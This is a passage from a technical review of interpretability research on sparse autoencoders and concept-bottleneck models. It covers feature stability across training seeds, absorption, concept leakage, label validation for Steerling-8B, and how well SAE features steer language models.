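Features found in only one run had worse descriptions on average, but some were very clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but doesn't give a complete list of what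 the model uses.

### How much the unstable features matter

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting point. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about 75 per cent did. This is much higher than in the earlier study, but the model was different, the dictionary was half the size, and the test ignored the encoder vectors.

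About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The researchers then deleted features from the reconstruction, removing four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

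The runs therefore differ most in features that individually matter little. This weakens the second premise for the most important features, but 38 per cent of the dictionary's features fall between the two groups.

Stability also distinguishes a trained model from one with random weights, which description scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

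### The same space with different axes

A feature can fail to reappear in a second run because that run describes the same part of activation space with different directions. For example, a dictionary with directions along the two axes represents the activation (3, 1) with strengths 3 and 1. Another dictionary, with the diagonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), represents it with strengths of about 2.83 and 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, using two features.

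Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run occupied a region that also accounted for most of the unstable features in other runs. But that region effectively spans about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so it doesn't narrow the possibilities much. Their evidence from synthetic data is clearer. They created 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, whereas features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

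The example may also help to explain why the type of SAE matters. TopK counts active features, so it treats the two descriptions of (3, 1) as equally good. An L1 penalty adds up the strengths and prefers the first, at 4 against 4.24. In GPT-2, L1 SAEs were indeed much more stable, although they reconstructed activations less accurately:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
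|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that SAEs can behave alike without learning the same features.

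### What changes in a larger dictionary

Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by copying features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A copied feature that reduced the reconstruction error carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that increased the error duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented.

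Larger dictionaries contained both new features and finer versions of existing ones. An SAE with 1,536 features, for example, had one for "make sure" that had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. The finer versions come from feature splitting, in which a feature for mathematics, say, might split into features for algebra and geometry. This is the harmless difference in detail that the objection describes. Splitting lowers the loss because a specific direction fits its own cases more accurately than a general one, without requiring more active features.

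Recombination is harder to defend. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a small SAE can learn six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one. If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and each has length 1, their sum has length √2. The L1 penalty then falls from 2 to about 1.41, and the number of active features falls from two to one. The loss therefore rewards the larger SAE for learning combined features that the model doesn't have.

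Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the second SAE did not fully break them down.

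Evidence from outside the training data could sometimes decide between such dictionaries, which would undermine the third premise. If the SAE's training data contained no green triangles, the nine-feature dictionary would have no feature for one, but the six-feature dictionary could still describe it. If the model handled green triangles correctly, that would be evidence for the six-feature dictionary. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

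### When "short" silences "starts with S"

Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which then stays inactive in cases where it should be active. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead.

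The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity to a probe for that property was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers asked Gemma for the word's first letter, deleting this feature affected the answer far more than deleting any other. If they first removed the feature's "starts with S" component, deleting the rest had little effect. Gemma was still using the first-letter information, even though the feature that seemed to represent it was inactive.

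The sparsity loss encourages this whenever one concept implies another. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the rest of what "short" means, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is s + w. An SAE can describe it in two ways:

- With separate features s and w, each at strength 1, the penalty is 2.
- With a single feature s + w at strength 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41.

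Both reconstructions are perfect. Because "short" always starts with S, the specific feature for "short" can include s without ever adding it by mistake, and the general feature remains available for other words. Chanin and colleagues prove that, with a penalty that adds up the feature strengths, the loss falls steadily as more of s moves into the specific feature. Training can therefore produce absorption gradually. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

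Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a feature is correct. The same loss pushes every run toward absorption, so a feature could reappear each time with the same gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly caution that recurrence doesn't show that a feature's description is right.

### Making features more consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reject the pessimistic reading of the seed results in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. If features recur, researchers can reuse their descriptions instead of writing new ones for each SAE. They propose measuring consistency by finding the best one-to-one pairing between the features of two dictionaries and averaging the pairs' absolute cosine similarities. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations, and higher scores went with more similar descriptions of the paired features.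 Because the score is an average, 0.80 does not mean that 80 per cent of features match. For example, 60 per cent could match perfectly while the other 40 per cent have a similarity of 0.5.

Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of k features from a dictionary of m, and no two different sums of k features give the same activation. Then a suitable set of examples determines the dictionary completely, apart from the order and scale of its features. The number of examples that guarantees this is

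k × C(m, k)²

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. For the GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features and 64 active, this comes to more than 10³⁶⁰. Fewer examples may be enough, but those SAEs also leave about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the theorem's assumption of exact sums doesn't hold. In a small synthetic test that met its assumptions better, TopK directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. In GPT-2, both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 SAEs were the more consistent, so the synthetic ranking may not carry over to real models.

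Another remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the combined set. This set reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Some features became less stable during the final training, which suggests that directions that depend on the seed can still help with reconstruction. Others have tried tying directions to typical activations, or training on text the model generated.

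### Whether SAE hierarchies are meaningful

Matryoshka SAEs, whose early features must reconstruct activations without the later ones, are a leading remedy for absorption. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues tested two versions of Matryoshka SAE and four other types of SAE on image models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). They linked general "parent" features to specific "child" features based on how often the two were active together. In a good hierarchy, a "tennis racket" feature should be more specific than its parent, "tennis", and an image that activates it should activate "tennis" at least as strongly.

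Even ordinary TopK SAEs contained sensible groups of features, but parent and child features were often not active together. They were active together more often in both Matryoshka versions. The version with nested dictionary sizes, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed for language models, mostly learned abstract features with no clear order from general to specific. The other version, which nests the limits on the number of active features, was the only method that produced a substantial hierarchy of more than two levels. One branch went from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs.

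A milder form of absorption remained in both. Parent and child features could be active together, but a stronger child tended to weaken the parent. Another type of SAE, with a built-in hierarchy, activated parents and children together but often placed the more abstract feature below the more specific one.

A hierarchy can also be faithful to a model without matching how people organise concepts. One parent feature in CLIP covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for several of them. The study's measures are automated and cover only images, so they can't establish whether language-model hierarchies are meaningful.

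### Many explanations of one small network

The problem also arises without SAEs. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. When they started instead from two algorithms for XOR, 159 ways of matching the algorithms to the network's activations passed every intervention test.

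Wider networks had more explanations, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. These counterexamples in tiny networks show that the usual tests can't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't prove that large models lack one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it.

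### What a fixed concept list settles

Equally good models can work differently inside, so faithful explanations of two such models could contradict each other. Madsen and colleagues respond by giving every training run the same list of concepts, way of representing a missing word, and formula for splitting the output.

They define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description for people. Because the descriptions are fixed, a concept has the same name in every run, so nobody has to search another run for the counterpart of "contract law", as they would with an SAE feature.

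The variable, however, is learned in training. Two runs could both detect contract law correctly but learn different vectors for it, because the concept loss constrains the strengths and not the vectors. The concept might contribute 1.8 of a logit of 5 in one run and only 0.4 in the other, with discovered concepts making up the difference. The strengths on individual words could also differ between runs, since the labels apply to whole chunks. The explanations would then use the same vocabulary but give different reasons for why the model chose a word. Both could be correct if the two models work differently, but a shared list can't show whether they do.

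The discovered concepts don't even share names across seeds. In Steerling-8B, about 101,000 of them occupy 256 dimensions, or nearly 400 per dimension. In the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the features that did not reappear were those crowded into a small subspace, at 10 per dimension. The discovered concepts may therefore depend especially strongly on the seed, although they are trained with different losses from an SAE's.

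The argument for a fixed interface rests on the design of the training procedure, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could train a small concept-layer model several times, changing only the seed, and run each version on the same text. They would then compare each labelled concept's strength and its contribution to the same logits across versions. They would have to pair up the discovered concepts before comparing them, as Paulo and Belrose did. The results would not be directly comparable with those for SAEs, because a new seed would change the whole model and not just the dictionary. For a fairer comparison, researchers could also fit an SAE to each retrained model and measure how well the SAE features agree across models.

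## Whether a label describes what its feature encodes

A fixed concept list gives a concept the same name in every training run, but the name can still be wrong. Suppose a variable called "contract law" also responds to tax advice. A reader may know exactly how much the variable added to a word's logit and can still misunderstand why the model chose that word. Labels on SAE features can mislead in the same way.

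### How a concept comes to carry extra information

The usual fault in a concept layer is leakage, where a concept's strength carries information beyond what its label says. Strengths between 0 and 1 leave plenty of room for this. Suppose a model estimates two concepts, and the right answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. It could give concept A these strengths:

- 0.9 whenever A is present
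- 0.3 when only B is present
- 0.1 when neither is present

If we count any strength above 0.5 as "present", the model is always right about A. But we can also tell whether B is present from whether the strength is 0.3 or 0.1, so this one number is enough to get the answer right every time.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on this task. When they gave the concept loss very little weight, the strengths for one concept followed the answer more closely than they followed the concept. In their example of how this could harm a patient, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Training can push signs of spread into the strength for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes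 the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

The problem has been known since at least 2021. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Margeloiu and others examined saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output, and found that a model can estimate a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. Mahinpei and others then showed that graded strengths let the final classifier use information about other concepts or about the answer itself.

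*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses information theory to describe the cause. It distinguishes a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, from a minimal one, which keeps nothing else. The concept loss rewards only sufficiency. In joint training, the task loss rewards any extra information that helps with the answer, so it discourages minimality.

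### Measuring leakage and preventing it

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the model's estimate ĉ of a concept with the true value c:

leakage = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y), or 0 if this is negative

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. In the example, if A and B are independent and each is present half the time, knowing the true value of A removes 38 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the leaky strength removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A model's score is the average leakage over its concepts.

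Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, applied this measure to six types of concept bottleneck. Three pass graded strengths to the classifier and three pass only yes-or-no values. The yes-or-no models leaked almost nothing, while the graded ones leaked on all three image collections. The models' accuracy at classifying the images suggests what the leaked information was worth:

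| | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Graded strengths | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
| Ordinary network | 73% | 77% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concept labels gets about 12 per cent of images right. The standard graded model got 71 per cent right while estimating its concepts with 99 per cent accuracy, so most of its success must come from information that the concepts' names don't cover. Yes-or-no values are a good remedy when the concept list is adequate, as it is for the birds, where they barely reduce accuracy.

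A low leakage score can be misleading in two ways. Small leaks can add up, since 40 concepts that each leak enough information to remove 2 per cent of the uncertainty about the class could together remove 80 per cent. A model can also score well because it doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one design, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck, and explains that the design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

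Yes-or-no values also don't guarantee that a concept responds to the right evidence. Alshami and colleagues used three methods to estimate which parts of an image had affected each concept. On Pascal-Part, at most 10 per cent of the evidence for a part of an object lay within that part, for all three methods and for both graded and yes-or-no values. This is partly to be expected, because the parts are small. Their test with edited pictures of birds is stronger evidence of a problem. When one attribute was replaced with another, every type of model detected the new attribute about a third of the time or less, which is worse than chance. The models seem to have memorised which attributes go with each species.

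Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists for real tasks nearly always lack something important, and a model that doesn't leak will then be inaccurate. For example, it can't reliably identify reptiles without a concept for scales. Espinosa Zarlenga instead proposes training the model to predict well when a user has supplied the true value of every concept, so that the leaked information helps without interfering with corrections.

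This is a good argument about usefulness, but it doesn't make the explanation accurate. A radiologist who reads that "bone spurs" raised a grade can't tell how much of the effect came from bone spurs. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain any model's predictions, whether or not the model leaks. That is true, but the missing information can at least be kept in a part of the model that doesn't have a misleading name, such as Steerling-8B's discovered concepts or its remainder.

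### Checking Steerling-8B's labels

The strengths of Steerling-8B's labelled concepts are graded, so they can leak, meaning they can carry information beyond what the labels describe. Teacher forcing limited this risk until Madsen and colleagues phased it out during mid-training. None of their four interpretability measures tests for leakage directly, but the researchers did check the labels in a study with human raters.

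The study used lists of words with high lift. A word's lift is its frequency in text that has the concept's label, divided by its frequency in all text. If a word makes up 2 in 1,000 words of contract-law text but 1 in 10,000 words overall, its lift is 20. Nine people shared the lists for 100 concepts, without seeing the concepts' names. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 responses, 55 per cent were a 4 or 5, 27 per cent were a 3, and 17 per cent were a 1 or 2.

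Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first stage | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 |

The Atlas labels clearly describe something real in the text. They scored higher than the human names, but the comparison favored the language model, which had read 50 to 100 of the tags behind each concept, while the people had seen only a list of words. The lead was smaller for the least coherent lists, at 0.22 points compared with more than 0.5 for the rest. This suggests that the model wasn't merely inventing fluent names, since those should do about as well whether or not the words made sense.

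However, this study tests the labels against annotated text, not against the variables that Steerling-8B learned. If the model's "contract law" variable responded to something else entirely, the ratings would have been the same.

For the trained variables, Madsen and colleagues rely on known concept alignment, a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how well the tokens each concept promotes fit its label. A 4 means that the tokens mostly fit, and a 3 means that a significant number are off topic. The average was 3.73 after pretraining, 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after training to follow instructions.

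This is decent evidence of how the concepts affect the output, but not of when they are active. A variable that promotes "clause" and "breach" would score well even if it were active mainly on recipes. The judge, Mistral Small 3.1, also tagged the text and named the concepts, and the human study doesn't show how closely the judge's ratings of trained vectors match people's.

Madsen and colleagues consider the score informative because no loss trains a concept's vector to promote words that fit its label. This was true of pretraining, but during the steering phases of mid-training they added a loss that rewarded the model for producing a concept's high-lift words when they injected its vector. The score rose by only 0.04 over all of mid-training, so nearly all of the alignment existed before this loss could affect it.

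The independence loss rose from 1.546 to 2.863 during instruction tuning, which is less reassuring. More overlap between the labelled and discovered parts could mean that some of what the model encodes about contract law is now in discovered concepts. The label might still be right, but its listed contribution would cover only part of the model's use of contract law.

It's hard to say how much worse the overlap became, because the loss also depends on the size of the two parts. The loss would have risen by about the same amount if both parts had just become 17 per cent larger, since 1.17⁴ is about 1.87. A version of the measure that corrected for size would settle this doubt. Even then, some overlap is harmless. Contracts tend to be formal, so a labelled concept for contracts and a discovered one for formality will vary together even if neither contains anything it shouldn't.

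### Why SAE descriptions can look better than they are

A description based only on a feature's strongest activations can miss what else activates it. For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature, other text accounted for only 2 per cent of the strong activations but nearly 20 per cent of all activations.

The choice of negative examples can hide the opposite error, a description that is too broad. Suppose a feature is active in 1 passage in 1,000, and its description fits 1 in 100, including all those that activate the feature. A typical test might use 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. The description will fit all of the first 50 and, on average, fewer than one of the others, for an average score above 99 per cent. Yet in ordinary text, nine out of ten passages that fit the description don't activate the feature.

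Harder negative examples would expose this. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend checking whether the same description fits unrelated features, and choosing test cases to suit the claim. For example, a feature should respond to past-tense verbs the describer never saw if its description is "past tense", but needn't if its description is "the word *went*".

Even tests of the same examples can give different results. Alshami and colleagues took the 15 images that most activated each feature of several image models and measured in two ways whether the feature had one meaning or several. A measure based on written descriptions ranked two SAE-based models among the worst for mixed meanings. A measure based on visual similarity found their features mostly free of mixed meanings, as earlier user studies had. Alshami and colleagues trust the visual measure, which they devised, and the user studies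 give it some support. But neither measure could detect a second meaning that appears only when a feature is more weakly activated.

### How closely a feature can fit a concept

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of its examples and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. Several features can also work as a group, which counts as active only when all of its members are. They define three levels of fit:

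- A feature detects a concept if it is active on every example, though it may be active on other things too.
- It separates the concept if it is active on every example and on nothing else in the data.
- It approximates the concept if the two sets match, to within a stated error, across the whole activation space, including activations unlike any in the data.

Suppose an activation held only a temperature, and the data contained only 5, 20 and 35 degrees. A feature that is active above 28 degrees separates "hot day" from the rest, but it's a poor approximation because it would also be active at 500 degrees. A feature that is active above 10 degrees detects "mild day" but doesn't separate it, since it is also active on hot days. No single ReLU feature can separate "mild day", because each one is active on everything to one side of a threshold. Two features can separate it together if one is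 active above 10 degrees and the other below 28, since they are both active only on mild days. But no group of features can separate "extreme temperature" this way, because features that are all active at both 5 and 35 degrees are also all active at 20.

Roughly stated, Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of features in a ReLU SAE can separate a concept only if nothing else in the data lies between the concept's examples. Some labels therefore can't exactly fit any group of features, however large the dictionary. The result concerns the best possible features, which training may not find.

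Most tests of SAE descriptions check whether the label fits when the feature is active. Detection requires the feature to be active when the label fits, and it fails more often than descriptions suggest. One reason is absorption, as when the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short". If a concept is rare, a simple error rate can be low despite such failures. For a concept that applies to 1 token in 1,000, a feature that is never active disagrees with the label on only 0.1 per cent of tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead use the F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on most of the concept's examples and on little else.

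### When the concept list conflicts with the model

A label can also mislead because the list of concepts it comes from leaves out something the model represents. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. On a round Earth, a traveller who goes below the surface gets closer to both poles at once. The two distances don't change as the person expects because depth isn't on their list of concepts.

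To look for missing concepts, the researchers compare pairs of labelled concepts with the features of an SAE. A pair is frustrated if the two concepts oppose each other but a feature aligns with both or opposes both, or if they align with each other but a feature aligns with one and opposes the other. The frustration score gives more weight to directions that affect the model's answer. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the score was significantly higher for the round Earth (p = 0.005). A version based on ordinary cosine similarity did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.12).

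Frustration is a useful hint that a list is incomplete, but it isn't a contradiction in the model. For example, two directions 120 degrees apart have a similarity of −½, while a direction halfway between them has a similarity of ½ to both. The score also uses the strongest conflict for each pair, so a large dictionary will probably contain some conflicts by chance. The simulations used the flat Earth as a null baseline, but researchers would need a different one for a real model, such as random directions in place of the SAE's features.

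### Names given before and after training

A variable in a concept layer can encode more than its label describes, because the label is fixed and training adds whatever else improves the predictions. An SAE's features are fixed before anyone labels them, and the labels are often too broad because whoever writes them generalises from a few examples.

These faults mislead people in different ways. A doctor who reads that "tumour grade" drove a recommendation may attribute to the grade an influence that came from signs that the cancer has spread. Someone who monitors a model with a feature named "deception" will miss real deception if the feature is active only when fictional characters lie, and they could not tell this from the name.

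A label that fits an SAE feature only loosely is much easier to fix than leakage in a built-in concept layer. Researchers can rewrite the label without changing the model, whereas removing leakage usually requires retraining. But leakage is easier to measure, because the annotations define what each concept variable was supposed to encode. SAE features have no such standard, and a better label can always turn out to have exceptions too.

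Overstated labels and leakage can each occur in both sparse autoencoders and built-in concept layers. People name Steerling-8B's discovered concepts after training, so the names can overstate what the concepts encode. AlignSAE's slots have labels from the start, but one of its losses is designed to make them encode information beyond those labels.

Madsen and colleagues already have much of what they would need to better test Steerling-8B's labelled concepts, because their steering phases used about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual tokens. With similar labels on unseen text, they could check whether each concept's variable is active where its label applies and inactive in similar passages where the label does not apply. They could then test for leakage by measuring whether the variable's exact strength predicts the next word better than the label does.

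## Whether changing a feature changes the output as predicted

We can know exactly when a feature is active without knowing how it affects the model's output. To find out, researchers change the feature and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

The prediction can be strict or loose. Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition requires a numerical prediction, such as a fall of 1.8 in one logit. Most steering studies test only whether the model's text moves towards the named concept, and most of the available evidence is of this looser kind. A feature can pass the looser test even if nobody could have predicted the size of its effect.

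### Controls for an intervention

Suppose a researcher wants to set feature i of an SAE to a new strength, t. One way is to encode the activation, replace α_i with t, and pass the decoder's output to the rest of the model. But this discards the remainder, so the model's output would change even if t were the same as the old strength. Templeton and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the remainder back, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do the same. If ĥ′ is the reconstruction at the new strength, the edited activation is

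h′ = ĥ′ + (h − ĥ) = h + (t − α_i)φ_i

The second form shows that only the amount of φ_i changes.

In the earlier SAE example, the activation was (3, 1), the second feature had direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and the remainder was (0.25, 0). A token with the output vector (1, 2) had a logit of 5. Setting the feature to zero and keeping the remainder gives (1, 1), which lowers the logit to 3. The drop of 2 equals the feature's contribution. If the researcher discarded the remainder, the logit would be 2.75 with the feature set to zero and 4.75 with every feature unchanged.

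The new strength should also be realistic. A feature that never exceeds 5 on ordinary text may have strange effects at 50, because later layers have never received such an activation. Even if each feature stays within its usual range, the edit can create a combination that the model never produces. Steering usually needs strong edits, and even Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, call it "controlled damage".

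Any large enough change to a model's activations changes what it writes, so researchers need to compare their edit with random edits that move the activation equally far. Edits that set the same number of features to the same value can move it by very different distances. For example, if two features have vectors of the same length, raising one from 0.01 to 1 moves the activation much further than raising the other from 0.9 to 1. It also helps to know what score an unedited model would get, which is roughly 0.5 in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test.

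Finally, an edit may achieve its aim but have unwanted side effects. Madsen and colleagues found a simple case when suppressing concepts in Steerling-8B. They first considered subtracting from each token's logit in proportion to the token's alignment with the concept's vector. But this raises the logits of tokens with negative alignment. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" this way promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Their final method lowers only the logits of positively aligned tokens.

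### When a successful or failed edit misleads

The three-coordinate example based on work by Makelov and others shows that controlling the output isn't enough. The edit used a naturally occurring strength and left the rest of the activation unchanged, so it would pass two of the checks above.

Splitting the edit into parts shows the problem. The output in that example is the sum of the second and third coordinates, and the full edit raised it to 1 by turning (0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0). Changing only the first coordinate gives (1, 0, 0) and leaves the output at 0, while changing only the second gives (0, 1, 0) and raises the output to 1. The whole effect therefore comes from the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. In a real network, the researcher would split the direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't. If natural inputs differ only along the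 part that doesn't, the edit has worked through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two features' values, and both features equal 1 when a text is about contracts. Deleting either feature leaves the output at 1, so each looks unnecessary, but deleting both lowers it to 0. Researchers can look for redundancy by deleting features together, but 20 features already form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. They can also start from a text in which neither feature is active and raise just one of them to 1. In this example the output would rise to 1, which would show that the feature can produce the effect by itself.

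### Steering with typical SAE features

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways of steering two Gemma models. For each of four layers, they sampled 500 concepts from the automatically written descriptions of SAE features on the website Neuronpedia. The models then answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed them towards a concept.

A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

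| Method | Detecting the concept (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

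Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This takes almost no computation, yet it beat the SAE at both tasks.

Detection and steering scores are surprisingly weakly related. The linear probe was one of the best detectors and one of the worst steering methods. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor for steering. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, did much better at steering because they trained its direction for both detection and steering.

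Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels may explain some of the SAE's failure, since Neuronpedia's descriptions often name particular tokens and miss broader ideas. Prompting also has an advantage unrelated to how the models represent concepts, because they were trained to follow prompts. And a model could use a feature to understand text about a concept without that feature making it write about the concept. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about how useful SAEs are for control, but only indirect evidence about whether their features are faithful.

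### What changed when SAEs did better

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same kind of scoring on Gemma-2-9B and got SAE scores close to the published LoRA score on several collections of concepts. They mainly changed how they chose and labelled the features.

They took posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted whether the post had the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. To steer the model, they set each chosen feature to a fixed strength and left the remainder unchanged, testing 20 strengths for each feature.

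The editing procedure seems to explain little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also applied it to 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and the results were about as poor as in the original benchmark. They say Wu and colleagues used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept. The new SAEs were also sparser, with about 10 features active per token, but this made little difference in an additional test.

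Both the choice of features and the new names mattered. The selected features steered better than random ones even when both sets kept their Neuronpedia labels. Removing the check on each feature's effect on the output reduced performance only modestly. Features chosen only for when they were active also tended to push the text towards their tag. Bricken and colleagues found the same kind of agreement between when a feature is active and what it does to the output for Arabic script, in a much smaller model.

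The test had also become easier. Prompting improved with the new labels too, and still beat the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on the new concepts, so they compare the SAEs with LoRA's score on different, possibly harder concepts. If LoRA also does better on concepts like "baseball", the SAEs haven't caught up with it.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A typical SAE feature with an automatic label steers poorly, but a carefully selected minority steer well. This is encouraging for someone asking whether SAEs ever find directions that control a model, but less helpful for someone who needs to control one particular concept, because that concept may not be among the good matches. This may also be why labelled examples didn't help in the earlier benchmark. Wu and colleagues fixed the concept first and had to accept the best feature available,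 whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep whichever pairs of features and tags matched best.

### Correct directions that never activate

An SAE can also find the right direction but fail to use it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on an eight-dimensional toy model that represented 22 of its 32 features. Bal counted a feature as recovered if an SAE direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then deleted or steered the matching SAE feature.

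In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were causally inert, here meaning that the SAE feature never activated when the true feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, only two of the 22 were inert. Some inert matches had a similarity of almost exactly 1.

One cause is how the toy model stores pairs of features that rarely occur together. Suppose it represents "hot" as (1, 0) and "cold" as (−1, 0), and an SAE has a feature with the direction (1, 0). If we ignore the sign, this direction matches both perfectly. But when "cold" is present, the encoder computes −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The feature is inactive, so deleting it has no effect. Adding a negative multiple of the same direction would still steer the model towards "cold".

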